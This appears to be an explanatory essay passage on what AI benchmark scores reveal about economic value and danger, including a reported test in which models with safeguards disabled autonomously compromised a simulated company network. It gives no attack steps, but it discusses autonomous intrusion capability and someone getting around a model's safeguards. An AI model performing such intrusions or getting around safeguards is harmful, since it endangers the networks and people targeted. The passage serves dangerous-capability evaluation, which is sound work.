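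The 206 tasks in the GDPx benchmark come from fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, while the Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, video and architecture. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2. Both tests measure economically valuable work, but a trading firm would have reason to trust GDPx more, and an animation studio the Remote Labor Index.

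A sample also reflects when researchers collected it. Most of the freelance projects with known dates came from the previous five years. If clients start doing simple projects themselves with AI, the projects they still send to freelancers will be harder, and a fixed set of old projects will overstate how well a model would do in the current market.

### What scores show about danger

People who worry about dangerous AI systems want to know how badly a system could behave or how much harm it could do. Neither average performance nor a record of success measures this directly.

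An average limits how badly a system can do in a particular situation only if that situation has enough weight. If a system averages 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, it must score at least 0.80 in a situation with 5% of the weight, even if it is perfect everywhere else. In a situation with 1% of the weight or less, it could score 0. Scores also can't go below 0, so an animation that a client rejects and a fatal crash could both score 0.

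A system with a perfect test record may still fail often in wide use. If it passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses a day would produce about 3,000 failures a day. This limit assumes that the tests resemble actual use, but someone trying to make the system fail will look for situations that the tests left out.

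A model that does well on many unfamiliar tasks can probably also do harmful tasks of similar difficulty, so a high average score is a reason to test for harmful abilities. But a low average doesn't show that a system is safe. A program that could only break into computers would have almost no universal intelligence and could still do a great deal of damage.

A system that has had little success so far could still cause harm, because success depends on its tools and access. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Similarly, a model that has never caused harm may have lacked the opportunity, or its safeguards may have stopped it.

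The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of the two models, with their safeguards turned off, on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Both models compromised the network in every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. No model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

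The conditions differed from those of a real attack in ways that helped the models. They had no safeguards, faced no security team, and got a head start from an error in the setup, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The result therefore doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate under the same conditions could be as low as about 78%, and a test on a single network is weak evidence of how often it would succeed against others.

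For judging danger, though, whether a model can succeed at all may matter more than how often it does. The public version's record reflects both the model and its safeguards, so it would be a poor guide if someone got around the safeguards or another developer released an equally capable model without any. The test gives some idea of what might happen in those cases. It is less informative about GPT-5.6 Sol, because one success shows that a model has an ability, but repeated failures may mean only that it needed more time or better tools.
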